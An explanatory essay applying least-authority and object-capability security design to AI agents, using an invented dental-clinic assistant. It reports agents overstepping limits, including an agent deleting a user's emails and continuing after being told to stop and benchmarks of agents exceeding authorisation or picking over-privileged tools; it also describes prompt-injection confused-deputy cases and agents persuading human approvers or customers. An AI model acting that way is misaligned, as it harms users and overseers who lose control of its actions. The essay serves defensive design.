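# Applying least-authority design to the social and persuasive powers of AI agents

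## Least privilege, authority and object capabilities

Least authority is the computer security principle that a program should be able to cause only the effects its task requires. Engineers developed it for files, devices and networks, and many now recommend it for AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that they can act as well as answer. But agents also deal with people. An agent may remember a customer between sessions, write to that customer unasked, and describe options in a way that favours one. It is much less clear whether methods built for files and networks can limit an agent's memory of people, its outreach (contact that the agent starts) and its persuasion. That depends on how those methods work and what exactly they limit.

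### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when ordinary software around it acts on that output. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. If a user asks for an account balance, the model produces a request naming a lookup tool and an account number. The software runs the lookup and adds the balance to the model's next input.

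Engineers call this surrounding software the harness, but they do not agree on one definition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as a system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more functions, including deciding what the model sees, where the agent stores its state and when it has to stop. For questions of authority, the most important point is that the model only proposes tool calls, and the harness carries them out or refuses them. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, from the United Nations University (UNU), therefore recommends that institutions evaluate the model and the harness as a pair and apply least privilege to the agent's tools.

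### What least privilege asks for

That advice goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a practical reason that is less often quoted, which is that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to examine when someone misuses it.

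Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Current agent software often falls short of this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let a developer restrict which tools the model can call. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses whatever the policy does not allow. If a developer exposes a refund tool and adds no further checks, the model chooses the amount and the recipient.

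Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, protection should be easy enough that users routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their own idea of what they want to protect. Otherwise, they make mistakes or work around it. Much of the case for object capabilities depends on this principle.

### Permission and authority

The word "privilege" can mean either permission or authority, which Miller and Shapiro distinguished in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). A permission is what a program may do to an object it can reach directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, either directly or through its permitted dealings with other programs.

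Their example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file /etc/passwd, which lists the user accounts on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. But Alice may send messages to Bob, and if Alice's code copies the file's text into those messages, Bob can read it without either program breaking a rule. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission to read it. That authority comes from Alice's permissions to read the file and to send messages to Bob, and from the way Alice's code behaves. A reviewer who goes through the permissions will find both of these but learn nothing about the code's behaviour.

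According to Miller and Shapiro, permissions alone can show a reviewer either that Bob cannot read the file or that he might be able to. If no chain of permitted messages leads from the file to Bob, he cannot read it. If a chain exists, the reviewer has to study the programs along it to learn whether they pass the text on. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language. These distinguish what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do. They also distinguish limits that follow from the connections between programs from limits that depend on the programs' behaviour.

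An intermediary can also limit the authority it passes on. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, illustrates this with the same file, /etc/passwd. An ordinary Unix user has no permission to change the file but may run a command, also called passwd, that does. The command could delete the whole file, but its code only makes selected changes, such as setting a new password. By placing this carefully written program between the user and the file, the system's designers give the user authority over just one entry.

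Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Bob's case needs no correction under least permission, since Bob holds no permission on the file. Under least authority, Bob has too much authority if the task does not require the file, and the only remedy is to rewrite Alice or close the channel between them. Least authority is harder to check, but it is the rule that fits agents, whose intermediaries may be people as well as programs.

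### Two ways to copy a file

How little authority a program can manage with depends on how other programs tell it what to do. Miller and Shapiro show this with two Unix commands that have the same result. The first is

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
```

The shell, which is the program that reads the user's commands, passes cp two strings of characters. These are only names. To do its job cp must open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any name, cp must be able to open any file that the user can open. Its least authority therefore includes all of the user's authority over the file system. A stricter administrator could not reduce it without breaking the command. The alternative is

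```
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

Here the shell opens both files before cat starts and hands cat two open connections, one for reading and one for writing. Cat needs only these connections. On an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the rest of the user's authority, but an operating system could remove that authority and the copy would still succeed.

The lesson applies fairly directly to agents. An agent is like cp when its tool accepts any file path as a string, so the designer must either trust the agent's choice of path or add rules about acceptable paths. If the harness has already tied the tool to one open document, the agent is like cat.

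### Object capabilities

The connections that the shell passes to cat behave much like object capabilities. An object capability is a reference that identifies a particular thing, carries the right to use it, and cannot be forged. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" in their glossary, and Miller and Shapiro trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A file name is not an object capability, because any program can compose one. In a capability system, a program must hold the reference itself, so composing the right string does not give it access.

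In an object-capability system, everything is an object, a bundle of code and stored references. An object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. Messages can also carry references. All access therefore derives from earlier access, or in Miller and Shapiro's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no link between them can never acquire one, because no object holds the references needed to connect them.

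Habitat Chronicles lists three ways an object can get a reference to another object. It can create the other object, its own creator can give it the reference at the start, or another object can transfer the reference to it. Transfer has the strictest conditions. For Alice to give Bob access to a third object, Carol, Alice must already hold references to both Bob and Carol, and Alice's code must send Bob the reference to Carol. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that a designer who distrusts Bob can therefore prevent the transfer by never giving Alice a reference to Bob, without having to inspect what Alice does with Carol.

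Miller and Shapiro compare this kind of isolation to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. A buyer can type in financial data without fear of a leak, because the calculator visibly has no wires coming out of it. They set aside covert channels, through which programs leak information without sending a message, for instance by varying how long a task takes. They also treat plain data differently from access, because anyone who can work out a number has it without needing a reference. This difference matters when protecting what an agent knows about someone.

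Most operating systems instead use access control lists, which record for each file the accounts that may use it. Miller and colleagues call it a myth that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. Many people concluded that they were because both designs fit in a single table with programs down the side and files along the top, where an access list is a column and a program's collection of capabilities is a row. The table shows who has access at one moment but leaves out the rules by which access changes. It also leaves out the separate set of names for files that a system with access lists needs, which is why cp needed so much authority. And in practice access lists distinguish between user accounts, while capability systems distinguish between individual running programs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, have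 since proved within a formal model that the two designs are fundamentally different.

### Weakening a grant and taking it back

A bare reference gives its holder full and permanent access. That is often more than the holder needs, and critics of capabilities long argued that nobody could take one back once they had handed it over. The standard reply is a small program known as the Caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice has full access to a calendar and wants Bob to be able to read it for the length of one task. Alice creates a forwarding object and a switch:

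```
make_forwarder(target, allowed):
    connected = true

    forwarder.request(operation, details):
        if connected and operation in allowed:
            return target.request(operation, details)
        else:
            refuse

    switch.off():
        connected = false

    return forwarder, switch


reader, switch = make_forwarder(calendar, {"read"})
bob.start_task(reader)
...
switch.off()
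```

Bob receives the forwarder and has no direct access to the calendar. The forwarder passes on his requests to read entries and returns the answers, but it blocks requests to delete them because Alice allowed only reading. Passing on a weaker version of the access one holds is called attenuation. For AI agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that the holder of a capability should be able to derive a weaker one to delegate, but never a stronger one.

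Once Alice turns the switch off, the forwarder blocks every request. Bob still holds the same reference, but it no longer gives access to anything. If Bob has passed it to another program, that program loses access at the same moment. The pattern is easy to extend, and Habitat Chronicles mentions forwarders that expire on a date, allow a single use, or log each request together with the reason for the original delegation.

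This arrangement has two weaknesses. If the calendar returns a direct reference to itself in response to some innocent request, Bob can bypass the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro note that their simple version assumes this won't happen. Switching off Bob's access also doesn't take back anything he has already read.

The forwarder also complicates auditing. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Bob would be missing from that list, since he has permission to use the forwarder and only the forwarder has permission to use the calendar. Because Alice followed good practice, the officer can no longer tell from a list of permissions who can read the calendar, and also has to know what the forwarder does.

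### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is access that a program has because of whose account it runs under, whether or not its task needs it. The program can use this access without presenting anything or specifying which right it is using. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs a window to draw in, the player's key presses and clicks, and perhaps one file for a saved game. On an ordinary computer it runs with all the player's authority, so it could search the player's email and sell what it found while the operating system worked as designed.

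Systems can ask the user before each sensitive operation, but Habitat Chronicles calls experience with this obvious fix "pretty dismal". Approving is almost always the right answer, so people learn to approve without reading. Many of the questions also concern internal details that users can't judge. Such prompts fail Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability.

Capability designs treat an action the user would take anyway as permission. When a person picks a document in an "open file" window, the operating system can open that document and give the word processor a reference to it and nothing else. Choosing the file also authorises its use, so the person answers no extra question. This model is attractive for agents, but it depends on the user selecting something specific, and a user who types "sort out my travel for next week" has selected very little.

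### The confused deputy

A program with ambient authority is dangerous even when its authors are honest and its code is correct. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file named (SYSX)STAT, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it open the file,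 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access there. Checking only for (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the check for each new one. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

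Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had authority from the operators to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Capabilities avoid this problem. The operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user gives it a reference to the output file. The compiler writes statistics using the first reference and debugging output using the second. A user who cannot write to the billing records has no reference to them to pass on, and typing their name does not grant access.

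An AI agent with access to its user's accounts closely resembles that compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message includes a payment request written by an outsider. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

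The paper lists three differences from the older cases. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, other agents and outside services. The hostile request arrives as ordinary content in a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to supply it as an explicit argument to a program.

These differences weaken Hardy's remedy, which worked because the compiler's code kept two references apart and always used each for its own purpose. A language model reads the user's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and may use any reference available to it for a purpose it found in either. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused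 deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of a language model's confusion, chiefly through fixed rules in the software outside the model. David C also recommends a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

Capabilities therefore do less here than they did at Tymshare, but they are still useful. If the invoice agent holds a read-only reference to the inbox and no reference that leads to a payment service, even through another agent, then no wording in any email can make it pay. The connectivity rule guarantees this regardless of the model's judgement. An agent that must also pay invoices is harder to protect because it needs both kinds of access, so the protection has to come from the terms of the grant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes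 that those terms state the resource, the permitted operation, limits on the values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the grant on, and which steps need someone's approval. These are easy to specify for a payment. The resource is one company account, the operation is a transfer to a supplier already on file, and the limit is a sum of money.

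## Listing what an agent can do to people and through them

Permission to remember, contact or persuade people is harder to specify than permission to make a payment, and current lists of agent permissions barely cover these powers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that add-on skills for agents should declare the permissions they need, much as phone apps do. Its list includes reading and writing files, running shell commands, network access, sending messages, using credentials and calling other tools. Only sending messages concerns people directly, and an agent with that permission could remind one patient of an appointment or write to everyone in the address book every night.

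*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents. Permissions should match the current task and change with it. The practical guidance covers checks on tool access, rate limits and isolated environments. Task-based permissions suit persistent memory less well, because persistent memory is meant to keep information after the task ends.

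Some software already supplies these powers together. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that *Agents of Chaos* examines, connects a model to persistent memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. A scheduler and a messaging channel are enough for outreach, since they let the agent write to someone unprompted. A business that installs such software has to separate the powers before it can limit them.

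### From powers to grants

Every grant needs an object. "Memory" is too broad, but a stored record about one identified person is specific enough. For outreach, the object is a channel to one person under one sender's name. Persuasion is harder because its object is a decision someone else makes, such as whether to have their teeth whitened. No program can hold a reference to that decision, but a designer can still name it and limit when the agent may bring it up.

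| | Memory | Outreach | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A record about one person | A channel to one person | One person's decision on one matter |
| Operations | Read, add, correct, delete, disclose | Start a conversation, reply, call, post publicly | Inform, compare, recommend, repeat |
| Person | Whose record | Which recipient | Whose decision |
| Purpose | Which task needs the record | What the message is for | Which options the agent may raise |
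| Number | Records and fields per task | Messages per person and in total | Mentions per person |
| Time | How long the record lasts | Hours, and gaps between messages | When the agent may raise the matter, and when it must stop |
| Identity | Whose account the agent reads with | Whose name the message carries | Whom the agent speaks for, and who profits |
| Outside any limit | What the model infers from permitted fields | What the recipient does next | Wording, emphasis, omissions and their effect |

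Several of these limits fit the scheme in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the values in the call, how much data comes back to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. A message's recipient and payload are both values in the call. Checking a recipient against a list is simple, but it is much harder to check a payload of ordinary prose, which contains most of what makes a message persuasive.

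Limits based on purpose are also hard to enforce, because a tool call doesn't show why the agent made it. The same paper discusses PAuth, a system that derives the limits for a task from its description in ordinary language. Such descriptions can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. Where the task allows it, replacing the purpose with a fact that software can look up is safer. For example, the designer can require each message to refer to an existing appointment in the coming week, instead of allowing messages "for reminders".

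The difference between starting a conversation and replying to one also matters. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging a least-privilege mechanism by the attacks it stops, the legitimate requests it denies, and the burden it puts on users. A ban on all messages after 18:00 would protect patients from late reminders, but it would also block the reply to a patient who writes at 21:00 about a swollen jaw.

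### A dental clinic's assistant

The following example is invented, including all its figures. A dental clinic has 4,000 patients and an AI assistant that reminds them of appointments, rebooks them and answers their questions. It may also mention paid treatments. The clinic's manager could describe all this as "patient communication" and give the assistant the patient database and a tool for sending texts. Written out as separate grants, the job looks like this:

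| Grant | Object and operations | Limits | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | One patient's contact record: read the name, number and next appointment; add preferred hours and language | Only for the patient whose appointment or conversation is at hand; no treatment notes; additions expire after two years without a visit | Guesses, for example that someone who often cancels is short of money |
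| Remind | The mobile number on file: send a text | Two texts per appointment, in the week before it, from 9:00 to 18:00, in the clinic's name and marked as automated | Who else sees the phone; whether the text worries the patient |
| Rebook | The patient's own booking: move it to a free slot | Only after the patient confirms; three moves per booking | Which slots the assistant offers first |
| Answer | A conversation that the patient opened: reply | Directions, opening hours, prices and preparation for visits, at any hour; clinical questions go to staff | Tone, emphasis and omissions |
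| Mention treatments | The patient's decision about whitening or a night guard: state that the clinic sells it, and the price | Once in six months, in a conversation the patient opened, after answering the patient's question; never after a refusal | Wording; whether the patient takes it for the dentist's advice |
| Ask staff | The receptionist's message queue: send a request | Twenty requests a day | What the receptionist does with the request |

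The gain is largest for outreach. With a bare texting tool that sends one message a second, the assistant could text all 4,000 patients in about 67 minutes and then start again. Under the reminder grant, a patient with two appointments a year gets at most four reminders, which makes at most 16,000 texts a year for the whole clinic, each tied to a real booking.

The table achieves less for persuasion. Suppose the assistant mentions whitening once to every patient, and slanted wording leads 2 in 100 to buy it who would have declined after a plain description. Those 80 patients spend £20,000 at £250 each, yet the assistant has stayed within every limit in its row. The grant usefully keeps the subject from coming up constantly, but it does not make the mention fair. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends permissions that are "specific, understandable, and tied to observable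 behavior". A mention of whitening meets that test, but pressure usually doesn't, at least not in a form that simple software can count.

### People in the access graph

The last row of the clinic's table leaves out a larger problem. The assistant isn't permitted to change prices, but it can message a receptionist who is. Authority includes effects that a program causes through others, so a reviewer has to ask whether the assistant has authority over prices.

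The original model of object capabilities does not answer this. Miller and Shapiro divide the world into a computational system and an external world, with devices on the boundary. A program affects the external world only by sending a message to an output device, and the external world affects a program only through an input device. The model leaves open what happens in between. At the clinic, the assistant's request leaves through the receptionist's screen, and a new price comes back through the receptionist's keyboard. A graph that ends at the screen shows no path from the assistant to the price list. To find the path, the reviewer has to draw the receptionist as a node like any other:

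```
assistant can:     read bookings, move bookings,
                   text patients, message the receptionist

receptionist can:  change prices, issue refunds,
                   open patient files, cancel a dentist's day,
                   message the manager, dentists and suppliers

a patient can:     pay, complain, post a review,
                   message anyone the patient knows
```

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound authority. An arrangement-only bound uses only the connections. The reviewer starts with the assistant, adds everyone it may message, then everyone those people may message, and continues until the list stops growing. The bound is every action open to anyone on the list. One step brings in prices, refunds and patient files. Another adds the manager's control of the clinic's bank account and whatever the patients' relatives and employers can do. The bound soon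 includes almost everything anyone can do.

This is correct as an upper bound, since nobody can prove that a text message will not have distant effects. But it is too broad to help a designer choose between designs. Cutting the reminders from ten per appointment to two leaves the bound unchanged. So does cutting the patient list from 4,000 people to one, because that patient knows other people. The bound shrinks substantially only when the designer removes every channel to a person, and then the assistant cannot do its job.

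A similar calculation appears in recent work on groups of AI agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions together with those of every agent it can reach through a chain of influence:

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to agent $V$, and every agent counts as reachable from itself. Parisel presents this as a deliberate worst case and does not claim that influence amounts to command. To keep the graph manageable, Parisel draws a link only where two agents can communicate or share a resource, and where the resources they handle are far enough apart in the organisation. In the worked example, the graph omits a real link between two agents because its score of about 0.014 is below the chosen threshold of about 0.219. Both resources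 behind that score belong to financial controls.

This makes sense for finding surprising connections between departments. It is less useful in the receptionist's case, because the score measures the distance between resources, not how easily one party can sway the other. Parisel's graph also contains only AI agents, but one of its warning patterns applies to people too. In what Parisel calls decision manipulation, an agent that needs an approval can influence whoever gives it. The clinic's assistant is in much the same position whenever it asks the receptionist for a discount.

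The alternative, which Miller and Shapiro call a partially behavioral bound, takes into account how some of the intermediaries behave. Suppose the clinic's rule is that the receptionist changes a price only on the manager's written instruction. If the receptionist always follows it, a message from the assistant cannot change a price, and the reviewer can strike prices from the list. Similar rules might remove refunds and patient files, leaving a list short enough to use.

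A reviewer can often justify this kind of assumption about a program, such as the Unix password command, by reading its code. For the receptionist, the reviewer has to rely on a written rule and the expectation that a busy person will follow it. That expectation is a claim about human psychology, and it has to hold for every message the assistant might write, including one that falsely says the manager has already agreed.

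Even rare lapses add up over many requests. Suppose the assistant asks five times a day for price changes that the manager has not approved, and the receptionist refuses 99 in 100 of these requests. Over 20 working days, the chance that at least one of the 100 requests succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent, compared with zero under the behavioral bound. A 99 percent refusal rate is too optimistic if the assistant can try different wordings and keep the one that works, though a receptionist who has been fooled once may become more careful.

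Security specialists already treat this as a practical risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes guidance for software developers. The ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers confident, polished explanations that mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. The announcement names an incident for six of the ten entries but not for this one, so it is better evidence that specialists worry about the problem than of how often it happens.

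The clinic can rely less on the receptionist's judgement if the price system accepts a change only after the manager confirms it from the manager's own account. A message to the receptionist is then not enough on its own to change a price. The manager can also be persuaded, and the receptionist may pass on the assistant's argument in good faith, but the assistant now has to persuade two people, and the manager knows what the confirmation is for. A reviewer can therefore make a usable list by writing down, for each person the agent may contact, which serious actions that person can take alone. At the clinic, the next actions to list would probably be those involving refunds and patient files.

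### Earlier extensions of least privilege

Several writers have tried to extend least privilege beyond files and tools. The broadest attempt is Ozzie Gooen's *The Family of “Least X” Principles*, which aims to limit each component of an AI system along many dimensions at once. Its opening table lists ten, from intelligence and computing power to the predictability of outputs. Gooen wrote it in a few days with substantial help from Claude, and *About This Site* describes the material as exploratory and its recommendations as unvalidated in production, so it is best used as a checklist.

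Four of the principles bear on social powers. Least persistence means that a component should keep as little as possible between uses, and nothing by default. Its description specifically includes tracking patterns across users. Least context means withholding information about the user that the immediate task does not need. These two principles cover much of the memory column, although a clinic that strictly followed the default of keeping nothing would have to ask patients for their language preference at every contact.

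Least connectivity covers communication between components, not outreach to people. Gooen recommends one-way flows where possible and no ability to broadcast. A designer could extend the ban on broadcasting to the clinic, so that the assistant can text only one patient at a time. Least autonomy sets how much a component may do without oversight, on a scale from approval of every action to full independence. It can require a person to approve what the assistant sends a patient, but it doesn't limit what the assistant may try to persuade either of them to do. The principle of "Least Influence" applies only to coordinators, the components that hand out work to others, which should route work without directly causing outcomes.

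The names are not standard. Parisel uses "least autonomy" for a limit on what agents can do in combination, while Gooen uses it for a limit on their independence from oversight. OWASP's principle of "least agency" is close to Gooen's meaning. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead separates affordances from permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which an AI system can affect the world, such as a connection to an email server. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. A system may be able to open a social media site and read posts without permission to publish any. It may also have permission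 to publish but be unable to do so until it gains access to the site.

Stix and colleagues apply this to an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The proposed affordances are the email system, read access to the calendar, the internet and the user's files. The proposed permissions are to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. They remove internet access, because the task does not require it, and deletion, because archiving does the same job and the user can undo it. They then narrow what is left. The assistant might see only the current email thread, a calendar that shows busy times without details, and a single folder of files. The user might approve each email before it goes out.

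Most of these measures prevent leaks and data loss, and they would work equally well at the clinic. The assistant keeps its permission to send email, and Stix and colleagues suggest no limit on how many people it may write to or how often. Requiring the user to approve each email could catch a manipulative message, but they propose this so that the user can check the attachments.

Their guidance does address one form of manipulation. For every affordance and permission, they ask designers to consider whether a future system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. At the clinic, this would cover an assistant that talks the manager into giving it access to the price list. It would not cover an assistant that talks the receptionist into changing a price or pressures a patient into buying whitening, because neither gives the assistant new permissions. Their checklist also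 has a more general item about what undesirable behaviour each affordance or permission makes possible, and a careful reviewer might catch both cases with it.

The distinction between affordances and permissions also works less well for persuasion than for tools. A designer can remove an agent's ability to publish and leave its ability to read. But the clinic's assistant uses the same channel and the same language to answer questions about whitening and to sell the treatment, so the clinic cannot remove the affordance for selling without also removing the assistant's ability to answer.

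## Enforcing limits outside the model

The clinic's table of grants has no effect until something applies it. The quickest way to apply it is to paste it into the assistant's prompt, so that the model reads "at most two texts per appointment, from 9:00 to 18:00". The assistant would probably obey most of the time, but if it tried to send a third text, the texting tool would still send it.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

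Many agents keep their security rules in text files that the harness adds to the prompt. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that later text can override these rules, because only the model applies them.

A rule can also disappear from the model's working memory altogether. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the software appears to have lost the rule while condensing the material to fit. The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop.

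*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than their users have authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that also posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it fixes the error. The test environment deliberately leaves such actions technically possible, so the user's instruction is the only limit.

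Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the model, its settings and the harness. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures caused violations in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 17.6 percent for hostile instructions planted in the material. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, which a busy person might not do. The tasks come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so 19.2 percent is not an estimate for everyday use. It is still too high to rely on the wording of a request to limit what an agent does.

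Agents also tend to pick stronger tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios with six tools each, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three have more power, for example because they write directly to a database and skip the usual validation. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Failures made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool as its first tool in 5 scenarios, after one failed tool in 13, and after two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

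Better instructions help. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, telling them to follow least privilege and labelling each tool with its level of power. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of over-privileged tool selection fell from 38.4 to 2.9 percent. But they noticed that this rate excludes agents that escalate after trying every ordinary tool once, even though each of those tools would have worked on a second attempt. With these cases included, the model still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3 percent of scenarios, down from 77.2 percent. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as a complement to enforcement.

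*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of over-privileged choices, reports that models given a request about several targets tend to choose a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrow tool several times. An assistant asked to text five patients might similarly choose a tool that texts every patient.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the newer ones may do better. But the clinic sends up to 16,000 texts a year, so even one rule violation in every 1,000 texts could mean 16 a year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts a model's own restraint as a useful first filter but not as the only one, because nobody can verify that restraint against every possible input and it leaves no evidence that anyone applied a policy.

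### One tool call, step by step

The alternative is an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that checks every use of a grant. Suppose the clinic's assistant has to remind a patient of a check-up on Thursday. The model proposes a call:

```
send_reminder(booking_id = 5812)
```

The harness passes the proposal to code like this:

```
run(call, task):
    if call.tool not in task.tools:
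        return refuse("no grant for this tool")

    booking = bookings.find(call.booking_id)
    if booking is missing or not within the next 7 days:
        return refuse("no appointment due")
    if history.count("send_reminder", booking) >= 2:
        return refuse("two reminders already sent")
    if the time is before 9:00 or after 18:00:
        return refuse("outside permitted hours")

    recipient = booking.patient.mobile
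    text = template.fill(booking.date, booking.time)
    sms.send(recipient, text)
    history.add("send_reminder", booking)
    return "sent"
```

All five levels of restriction in *Authorization Architectures* apply here. At the tool inventory level, the harness shows the model only the tools this task needs. The first check is still necessary because a model can write the name of a tool it was never offered. At the invocation level, the code confirms that a reminder is due and that the patient has had fewer than two.

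At the argument level, the model supplies only a booking number and the harness looks up the phone number, so no message from an outsider can redirect the text to a different phone. At the data level, the template uses only the date and time, and the model gets back only the word "sent" instead of the patient's record. If the assistant delegates the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive this one function for a list of bookings, not the password to the clinic's messaging account.

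If a check fails, the model receives a refusal with a reason. It can reword the call and try again, but the count is still two. The code has to check the count and record the new reminder as a single operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both be checked against a count of one, and both would go through.

This structure also stops confused-deputy attacks. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks both the salary lookup and the email, because the task covers only reading the calendar and an untrusted invitation prompted both calls. As with the read-only invoice agent, the protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

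How much an enforcement point can check depends on where it sits. Code close to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but an agent may be able to bypass it by using another tool. Code at the service that carries out the action controls every request, but may be able to check only that the login is valid. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends several layers. At the clinic, the function above achieves little if the assistant also has a web browser and the password for the phone provider's website. The provider should accept texts only from that function, and could add its own daily cap.

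### Permissions computed for each task

A fixed grant suits the clinic because sending reminders is always the same job. A general office assistant gets different jobs every day, and any grant that covers all of them is too broad for each one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a design that works out the permissions from the task's description before the agent starts.

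The design has three layers, and the agent receives a permission only if all three allow it. A fixed list limits which permissions each department may ever use. A classifier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. A set of rules then removes dangerous combinations, such as reading the company database and sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

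Noyan evaluated this on 600 invented requests from a fictional company with six departments, each listed with the permissions it needed out of a possible fifteen. The classifier was a fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. To measure security, Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so granting all fifteen scored 31. Department ceilings alone cut this score by 27.9 percent. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

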